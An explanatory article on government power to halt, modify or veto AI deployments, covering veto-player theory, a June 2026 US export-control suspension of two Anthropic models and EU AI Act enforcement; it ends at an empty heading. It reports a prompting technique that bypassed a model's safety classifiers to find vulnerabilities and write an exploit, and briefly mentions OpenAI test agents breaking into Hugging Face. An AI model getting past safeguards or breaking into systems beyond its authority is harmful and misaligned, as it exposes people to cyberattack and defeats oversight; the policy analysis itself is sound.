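# Government Power to Halt, Change or Veto AI Deployments

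## What halts, mandated changes, permits and veto points are

Governments control many dangerous products by deciding who may sell or use them, and on what terms. A medicines agency can refuse a new drug, and an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. In the 2020s legislators, companies and researchers began to argue over whether public authorities should hold similar powers over artificial intelligence. The argument is about deployment, which means making an AI model or system available for use by the public, by customers or inside an organisation. A company that has trained a model deploys it as soon as it lets its own engineers work with it.

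Before a system is deployed, an authority can require a permit, an official approval needed to release or operate the system, and then refuse to grant it. After deployment, the authority can impose a mandated modification, a binding instruction to change the system, its safeguards or its conditions of use while it stays available. It can also issue a halt order, a binding instruction to stop offering or using the system, temporarily or permanently.

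### The three powers in familiar products

Prescription drugs show how a permit works. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the trial evidence and approved the drug. The company has to justify approval, and if the agency does nothing, the drug stays off the market.

Car recalls are an example of mandated changes. In December 2023, a federal safety recall covered about two million Teslas because of their Autosteer feature. The remedy was an over-the-air software update that added driver-monitoring alerts and restrictions, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law halts running machines. The cars stayed on the road. The degree of government compulsion varies between recalls. Manufacturers start many voluntarily, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, while others follow its investigations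 or orders it obtains through the courts.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest case of a halt order. In March 2019, after the second of two fatal crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred the aircraft from US airspace with immediate effect, letting only planes already in the air finish their flights. It acted within days of the crash, before investigators had established a cause. When the FAA lifted the ban in November 2020, it mandated specific modifications to each aircraft before it could fly again.

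The categories also overlap when a regulator suspends a permit, which has the effect of a halt order. California did this to Cruise, a driverless taxi operator, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A request is not a halt order even when a company complies with it, as OpenAI did in June 2026 when the US government asked it to delay its GPT-5.6 model.

European Union law also distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply of a product, from recall, which takes back or disables what the supplier has already delivered. American car law uses "recall" more loosely; Tesla, for example, took nothing back in its recall.

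### What a developer can change after release

Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. A model stops being a frontier model when newer ones overtake it. The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, general-purpose AI model, for any model that can perform many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products, including many models that were never near the frontier. Each model consists of numbers called model weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

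A hosted model runs on its provider's or a cloud company's computers, and users send it requests over a network. Because users never hold the weights, the developer can still retrain or replace the model after release, adjust the filters (separate programs that screen requests and answers), and change who has access, for instance by closing accounts or checking identities. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company withdrew in June 2026 after a US government directive, were the same model with different filters and different groups of users.

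The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and others run their own copies. The developer can release a better version later but cannot change the copies people already have, and anyone who runs a copy can leave out the filters.

### Veto points and veto players

A permit requirement creates a veto point, a stage at which one person or body can block a decision. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why some governments can pass reforms that others cannot.

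*Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (Immergut 1990) examines why health policy diverged in Switzerland, France and Sweden, when many observers believed doctors could block reform anywhere. In 1929 all three governments only subsidised voluntary health insurance. By 1970 Sweden had national health insurance and paid all its hospital doctors salaries, France had national insurance and controls on doctors' fees, and Switzerland still had no national insurance despite politicians' attempts to enact it. The strength of the profession does not explain the difference, because Swedish doctors lost the most even though they were scarcer than Swiss or French doctors and well over 90% of them belonged to a single association.

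Immergut argues that the countries differed in the chain of decisions a reform had to survive. In Sweden a disciplined parliamentary majority confirmed whatever the government decided, so opponents had nowhere to block it. In France under the Fourth Republic, coalitions were fragile, and doctors who sat in parliament for several of the governing parties could threaten to break up a coalition. In Switzerland opponents could force a referendum. In 1949 Swiss voters rejected a law on tuberculosis and compulsory insurance that had passed unanimously in one chamber and three votes short of unanimously in the other. Voters who expected to bear the costs of a law turned out at higher rates than those who expected to gain. Ministers learned to offer interest groups concessions early to avoid a referendum.

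The French case is the most persuasive because the institutions changed while the medical profession stayed much the same. The constitution of 1958 let the government legislate by decree, and within two years it had imposed the fee controls and salaried hospital posts that doctors had resisted for years. This supports the conclusion that veto points belong to political systems, whatever the reputation of the groups that use them. Three countries are a small sample, though. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021), which compares health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary, adds that an opposition's ability to block plans through a veto point depends on how stable relations are between parties, and between parties and voters.

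Where Immergut studied the stages, Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, studied the actors. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary for any change of the status quo. Constitutions create some of them, such as a president or an upper house, and coalition politics creates others, namely the parties in a government. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, turned this into a general theory. Each player accepts only outcomes that it prefers to the status quo $q$. If $P_i(q)$ is the set of outcomes that player $i$ prefers, then the outcomes that can replace the status quo are those that lie in every player's set:

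$$W(q) = \bigcap_i P_i(q)$$

Tsebelis calls $W(q)$ the winset of the status quo. Adding a player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it. Suppose a rule's strictness runs from 0 to 10 and now stands at 5, and each player prefers whatever is closer to its own ideal. A player whose ideal is 8 accepts anything above 5, and a player whose ideal is 6 accepts values between 5 and 7, so the two could settle on 6. If a third player joins whose ideal is 4, it accepts only values between 3 and 5, so no change is possible.

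The theory predicts that policy will be most stable where there are many veto players who are far apart in their positions and internally united. Tsebelis takes no view on whether stability is good. People will want a system that can change policy quickly if they dislike the status quo, and a stable one if they like it.

Extra veto points make a new AI system harder to release under a permit rule and a dangerous one harder to stop under a halt power, because the two start from different status quos. Under a permit rule the system is unavailable, and any body whose consent the law requires can keep it that way. A halt power applies to a system that is already running, so the veto players are those who must agree before it stops. In American workplace law, for example, Perez explains that an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must first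 petition a federal court, which is a veto point in the plant's favour.

The best-known use of the idea is in The American Interest's *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013), where the political scientist Francis Fukuyama criticizes the United States as a "vetocracy", a system whose checks and balances make it extremely hard for an electoral majority to decide anything. He contrasts Britain, where the House of Commons usually accepts or rejects the government's budget in a single vote within a week or two, with the United States, where a budget goes through months of committee work and bargaining. Fukuyama goes further than Tsebelis by arguing that the United States has too many veto players for its own good. *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that this criticism is too narrow and extends it to agencies such as the FDA.

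### Delay that works as a veto

A formal veto is a legal power to refuse, but the power to delay a project can also kill or shrink it. The standard example is the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects and lets anyone sue over the result. *Too Much Law and Too Little Infrastructure* (The American Interest, 2016), also by Fukuyama, reports that only 5 percent of these lawsuits overturn a project. But many banks and bond issuers will not finance a project while a suit is pending, the law sets no limit on the number of suits, and even the threat of one raises costs.

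A project that needs several approvals in a row can be blocked even when each reviewer usually approves. The Port of Oakland began planning in the 1970s to dredge its harbour for larger container ships. Several federal and state agencies had to approve the work, and opponents challenged each plan for disposing of the toxic mud. The final plan to proceed came only in 1994, at many times the original cost estimate.

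Review can be faster than this. In Germany, according to The American Interest, a single authority typically has around six months to finish a review, and objectors have one month to go to court. Fukuyama concedes that Germany has its own fiascos, including Berlin's new airport.

Delay is probably closer to refusal for a frontier model than for a harbour, because much of the model's value to its developer comes from being ahead of rivals. If a review outlasts that lead, the developer loses a good part of what it would lose from a refusal. However, a delay is not evidence that the reviewers made a mistake, since some of the projects stopped by delay should be stopped.

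### Wrongful stops and missed stops

Anyone with the power to halt or refuse a system can make two kinds of mistake. A wrongful stop blocks a system that would have done more good than harm, and a missed stop allows one that does more harm than good.

Perez illustrates both risks with the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button needlessly is also dangerous, because an abrupt stop can injure riders. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranksters, and it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Boston's transit authority ran a publicity campaign after McCluskey's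 death. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, it was stopped within about two minutes.

In each city, the authority's failure to order a stop had an identifiable victim, and the authority changed its practice. A wrongful refusal rarely has identifiable victims. Suppose a regulator rejects a drug that would have saved a few hundred patients a year. Those patients die of the disease they already had, and their doctors record it as the cause. No family can know whether its own relative would have survived with the drug, so the loss can only be estimated statistically, by comparing actual deaths with those expected if the drug had been approved.

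The contrast is weaker once a system is in use, because its users notice when they lose it. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and Perez reports that two drillers later went bankrupt. Whether or not the suspension was wrongful, the people it hurt could complain. Missed stops can also be hard to see when the harm is small for each person and spread across many.

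A little arithmetic shows why visibility matters. Let $p$ be the probability that a system does more harm than good, $M$ the loss from a missed stop and $W$ the loss from a wrongful one. Stopping has the lower expected loss when $pM > (1-p)W$, which is to say when

$$p > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

If the loss from a wrongful stop ($W$) equals the loss from a missed stop ($M$), an official should act when the probability that a stop is needed exceeds 50 percent. If $M$ is nine times as large as $W$, the threshold falls to 10 percent. An official whom the public blames only for missed stops has reason to treat $W$ as close to zero, and would then act on almost any suspicion. Pressure from a powerful developer can have the opposite effect, leading the official to ignore $M$.

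### Statutes that weigh and statutes that forbid

A protective statute forbids or delays projects to protect health, the environment, a species or a group of people. Under a balancing statute, an official weighs the harm against the cost of preventing it. American pesticide law, for example, requires regulators to judge whether a risk is unreasonable, given the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using the chemical. With an absolute statute, the legislature settles this trade-off in advance by forbidding a harm whatever the cost of preventing it. The Delaney Clause of 1958 bars any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however useful the additive and however small the risk.

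Other protective statutes, such as the National Environmental Policy Act, require only that officials study the harm before they decide. The US Supreme Court does not let opponents use the Act to overturn the substance of an agency's decision, so they sue over the quality of the paperwork, and the Act mostly gives them the power to delay.

A net-beneficial project is one whose total benefits exceed its total harms, whoever receives them. An absolute statute will block some net-beneficial projects even when officials apply it perfectly, whereas a balancing statute will block them only when officials misjudge the benefits or harms. Such mistakes are easy to make, particularly when the developer supplies most of the figures. A project can also be net-beneficial even though a small group bears nearly all the harm. Fukuyama complains in The American Interest that rights are much harder than interests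 to trade off against other goods, but people who favour absolute statutes want them for that reason.

### Where the positions part

Some people want governments to require a permit before a developer can release a frontier model. Others would allow release without a permit and give authorities only an emergency power to halt a model. A third group opposes any government veto. These groups disagree partly about how often protective statutes block projects that would do more good than harm, which is hard to measure because a wrongful stop leaves few visible victims. They also disagree about fairness, because a halt order may protect one group at the expense of another, and somebody has to decide whether the first group's gains justify the second group's losses. All sides need to know whether a halt order can still stop a model once copies of its weights are on computers that its developer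 does not control.

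## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, an American AI developer, to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the government had explicitly intervened to limit the release of a frontier model. The controls lasted eighteen days. No court ruled on them, and much of the public information about them comes from unnamed officials and people close to the company.

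### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using such models in cyber-defence. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, small AI systems that act as filters.

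The events leading to the suspension began at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about another matter, and officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models.

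Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), gives the fullest account of the Friday. Officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, according to a source at the company, a government caller gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further detail. The first written notice, a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that night. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

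Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not order a shutdown, and Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But the requirement took effect immediately, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A check at login would not have been enough because, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, many requests from foreign staff reach a model through a customer's internal tools and automated agents. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone and left its other models running.

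The permit requirement formally applied to only some users, but it effectively halted access for all of them. The difference matters for accountability because an official who orders a product off the market has to defend taking it from American customers. Lutnick never had to, because he had not formally ordered that.

### The legal route

Commerce sent its directive privately, but Bloomberg obtained the text and published it on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Perez, writing in October, still calls the directive unpublished and its legal basis unstated, although Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*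 (2026). Bloomberg's account, which News Times carried as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), adds that he gave no basis for thinking the restrictions necessary.

The chain of authority starts with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gave the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian goods and technology that bear on national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover physical goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

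When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations also treat that as an export to the person's home country. An American chip firm may therefore need a licence before an engineer shows a design to a foreign colleague in the same office. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose. The directive applied inside Anthropic's own offices because of this "deemed export" rule.

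BIS usually adds a control by making a rule, which takes time and gives companies a chance to comment. It can avoid the delay by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick's letter combined this tool with two powers. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in listed countries.

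The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the fear of diversion has some basis in the public record, given the models' reported capabilities. But it finds no precedent for using that fear to justify a worldwide licence requirement covering every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose. Concern about Russian military intelligence does not obviously explain why a Canadian programmer should lose access. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency review and public notice that section 4817 requires before it treats something as a controlled emerging technology.

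### Why weights are easier to control than remote use

Suppose that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do count as controlled technology. Commerce still has to show that a user abroad receives an export.

Export control applies fairly easily to model weights, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit because they are the technology itself. If Anthropic sent a copy to a laboratory in Seoul, the technology Commerce wants to control would have left the country. Letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco work directly on the weights looks much like handing over source code, which the deemed-export rule plainly covers.

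Both models were hosted, however, so a control on weights would have applied only to Anthropic's foreign staff, not to Fable 5's ordinary users. Rozenshtein notes that those staff included some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. To cover the public, Commerce had to take the harder position that typing a prompt and reading the reply is an export.

BIS itself had long held the opposite. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no source code or technology is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it reveals nothing. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls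 to remote access. The bill suggests that many members thought the government lacked this power, although legislators sometimes pass laws only to settle a doubt.

The government could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If remote users can copy a model's abilities this way, access may amount to release. The Harvard Law Review's essay finds a close parallel in the existing rules that weakens Commerce's position. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source code.

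Rozenshtein raises a better argument, based on the models' outputs. If a model writes a working exploit, that text may itself be information needed to develop a controlled cyber-weapon, and the provider has certainly released it to the user. This matches what officials said they feared. But the argument would support requiring a licence for dangerous outputs, whereas Lutnick required one for the models and didn't name any controlled item that their outputs would help someone build. It would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest, so the legal question depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

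Rozenshtein, writing before the letter's text came out, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Those who wrote after reading it were more doubtful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The doubters seem to have the stronger argument on remote use. Their case against any export controls on AI is weaker, since Commerce could put model weights on its control list. President Biden's administration did that in its AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025. Even that rule would have left Fable 5 available to the public.

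### Two accounts of the facts

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and former White House lead on AI, gave the government's account on X the next day. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos, and he described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The government then imposed the controls "reluctantly", he said in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware, and would lift them once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reproduces a Politico passage in which a senior official says that officials begged the company for hours before resorting to export controls.

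Anthropic described a much smaller problem. On 12 June it said that it had seen the technique produce only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that nobody had shown it a bypass leading to harm. It later tested weaker models on the same tasks and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

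The tests are strong evidence about what came through the filter, though the company ran them on its own behalf. Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had given her the report, so she is a useful witness but not a wholly independent one.

Officials were worried about the abilities behind the filter, though, and tests of weaker models cannot show whether a bypass would expose them. A bypass with a trivial result may be a first step towards unlocking Mythos-level abilities, or it may unlock only tasks that the classifiers block out of caution. Anthropic argued that the Amazon technique was harmless. It could point out that government, private and in-house testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak,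 a method that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. In response to the complaint about rival models, an administration official told Axios that none of them matched Mythos. Both claims could be true, because other models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report and still be far less capable than Mythos.

The two sides agree that officials asked for action before the letter arrived and that Anthropic did not take the models down. They disagree about how fair the request was. Sacks described a choice between fixing the models and withdrawing them, but security experts told the Financial Times that a fix of this sort would take weeks, in a report that The Irish Times ran as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. With 90 minutes to act, the company could only withdraw or refuse. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic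 as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that Trump said a week later that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and was no security threat, which fits poorly with his adviser's account of a reckless refusal.

Commerce may also have cleared the model beforehand. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the department had tested Fable 5 and approved it days before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had given its approval, while a source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had announced the launch date several times and nobody objected. No law required approval, so "approved" may mean only that the testers raised no objection. If the Financial Times report is right, one part of the department halted the model within days of another part approving it, and Amazon's finding was what had changed in between.

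Some officials may have wanted controls anyway. In the spring the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that this damaged trust and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Relations were also bad because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Officials complained to Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that the company had failed to "honor" the new executive order on AI security, although that order set up only a voluntary scheme. These disputes do not show that the security concern was a pretext, but they make it hard to say how serious a bypass would have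 to be before the government halted another company's model.

### The terms of return

Talks began that weekend and had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarise, officials first wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Most specialists think this is impossible with current methods, and Anthropic had said so when it launched the model.

Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, in a second letter described in Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 where the users were organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time. The controls on Fable 5 remained, so users chosen by the government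 regained the less restricted model before the public regained the safer one. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access on 1 July.

Anthropic trained a new classifier between the shutdown and the restoration. By the company's own figures, it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't show how well it would block a new technique. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and users whose requests it blocks get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic published no figure for these false alarms, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the added protection justifies them.

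Some false alarms are deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still gets nothing dangerous. Anthropic had made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says the Amazon technique falls within it. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did say that about the old safeguards, the case for the halt looks weaker.

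Outsiders cannot tell how far the government dictated the change. A US official had told the Financial Times that patching the bypass could end the stand-off, and the patch came before the controls were lifted. The government therefore appears to have required the new classifier, though there is no public order requiring it. Anthropic also promised designated government partners early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

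### A scale for judging bypasses

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to say how bad a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal scores each bypass on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | The bypass would speed up even an expert considerably |
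| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of targets | It works for many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | The method is already widely known online |

Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets, while the other two measure how soon the bypass could turn into a real attack. For the worst class of bypass, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain.

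The draft does not specify how to combine the scores, what result justifies a halt or who does the scoring, so a government that wanted to use the scale would still have to decide these things. The capability criterion compares a bypass with tools that are already available, so the same bypass becomes less severe as other models improve. This is sensible for measuring what one bypass adds, but the danger from the whole industry could rise steadily without any single bypass scoring high enough to justify a halt.

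### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of the partial approval for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but held back their general release. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans beforehand and was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not oppose extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*.

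The general release followed on 9 July, after a government request had kept the model from the public for thirteen days, as effectively as an order would have. According to Perez, the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements dating to 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with CAISI's predecessor.

OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just watched Commerce shut down a competitor's best models within hours. One person familiar with the Anthropic case had predicted to Axios that companies would not "screw with the White House" from then on, and called the result a de facto licensing regime. The public record does not show whether fear of a similar letter influenced OpenAI, which described the limited preview as the strongest path to a broader release. An informal request is in some ways harder on a company than an order, because a company that has agreed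 to a delay has nothing to challenge in court. The Anthropic letter at least cited legal provisions that a lawyer could challenge.

### The lawsuit and the later explanations

One customer sued the government over the Anthropic directive on 23 June. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, told the court that the harm from losing Fable 5 was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Bloomberg's report in Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It also argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Anthropic, which was still negotiating, responded to the suit by saying it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. Legion dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the controls, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit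 After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The case therefore left undecided whether remote use of a model is an export. A halt of under three weeks will often end before a judge can consider the merits, and the company with the most at stake has good reason to negotiate instead of suing.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest official explanation at a House committee hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he said that CAISI, another part of the department, was responsible for assessments. He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was necessary because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.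 Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

On 3 August five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration about both cases. They asked which legal powers it planned to use in future, how a company could present technical evidence or appeal, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. They also asked what authority the government had to informally request changes to a model while its developer faced a possible penalty.

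## What regulators in Europe and Asia can order

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, contains the kind of powers and appeal rights that the senators asked about. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, order a frontier model off the European market. The Commission has held that power since 2 August 2026 and had not publicly used it by early December.

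Regulators in Europe and Asia have stopped or restricted AI services, but mostly under laws that are not specific to AI. The best-known cases involve chatbots that mishandled personal data and an image tool that altered photographs to make people appear undressed. No regulator in those cases acted because a model was too capable.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, through a department called the AI Office. The rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. They are stricter for models with "systemic risk", a class that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

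*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating enforcement powers. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code. Draft procedural rules would extend this access to the model weights and the computers that host it, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

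Article 93 contains the power to intervene. The European Commission's *Article 93* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists three measures that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

- The provider must comply with its basic duties, such as keeping documentation and appointing a representative in the EU.
- The provider must reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it.
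- The provider must restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Only the second measure expressly depends on an evaluation, so the wording would allow the Commission to ask for a recall without having tested the model. That would be unwise, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a court would ask why something milder would not have worked.

The third measure is also limited, because it applies only to the market. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A withdrawal from the European market would not have stopped those tests. The Commission would have had to use its power to demand risk reduction instead, and nobody has yet established how far that power extends inside a developer's laboratories.

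Other bodies can prompt the Commission to act under these rules, but if it declines, they cannot halt a model themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers, and companies building on a model can complain about its provider. A panel of independent scientists can also issue a formal alert by simple majority, after which the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

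### What a "request" means

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. A request to withdraw a model is therefore effectively an order to halt it, although the Future of Life Institute notes that Article 93 contains no express duty to comply. The Commission can also fine providers for breaking the Act's other rules on models, for ignoring an information request or answering it misleadingly, and for denying access for an evaluation.

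The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts this at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Losing the European market could cost more. If a company earns a quarter of its revenue in Europe, a 3 percent fine equals 12 percent of one year's European revenue, so on money alone it might do better to pay the fine and keep selling. But it would then be openly defying a regulator that could bring further proceedings, which most large companies would want to avoid. Still, Article 101 carries no criminal penalties like those Lutnick threatened in his letter to Anthropic.

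The Commission can also settle a case by agreement. Before it requests a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law.

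The company thus helps to write the modification it is required to make. One advantage is that a formal decision states what the company must do, whereas Anthropic's talks with the US government in June left no public record of what the government had required. But the company knows far more about its model than the AI Office does, and may offer a fix that sounds better than it is. Breaking a commitment is also not one of the four grounds for a fine, so to fine the company, the Commission would have to treat it as a breach of some other duty.

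### The provider's right to reply

Article 94 gives model providers the same procedural rights that makers of other products have under EU market-surveillance law. An authority must state its exact grounds, tell the company how to appeal, and give it at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and then review the measure. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes and received no written reasons until that afternoon.

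Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, states that the court can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act.

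These rights may not protect a company from a wrongful stop. EU court cases often take years, and filing one does not automatically suspend the decision being challenged. A developer could ask for interim relief, but would have to show urgent and serious harm. Rivals may overtake a frontier model within months, so winning the case after that could be worth very little to its developer.

### The first four months of enforcement

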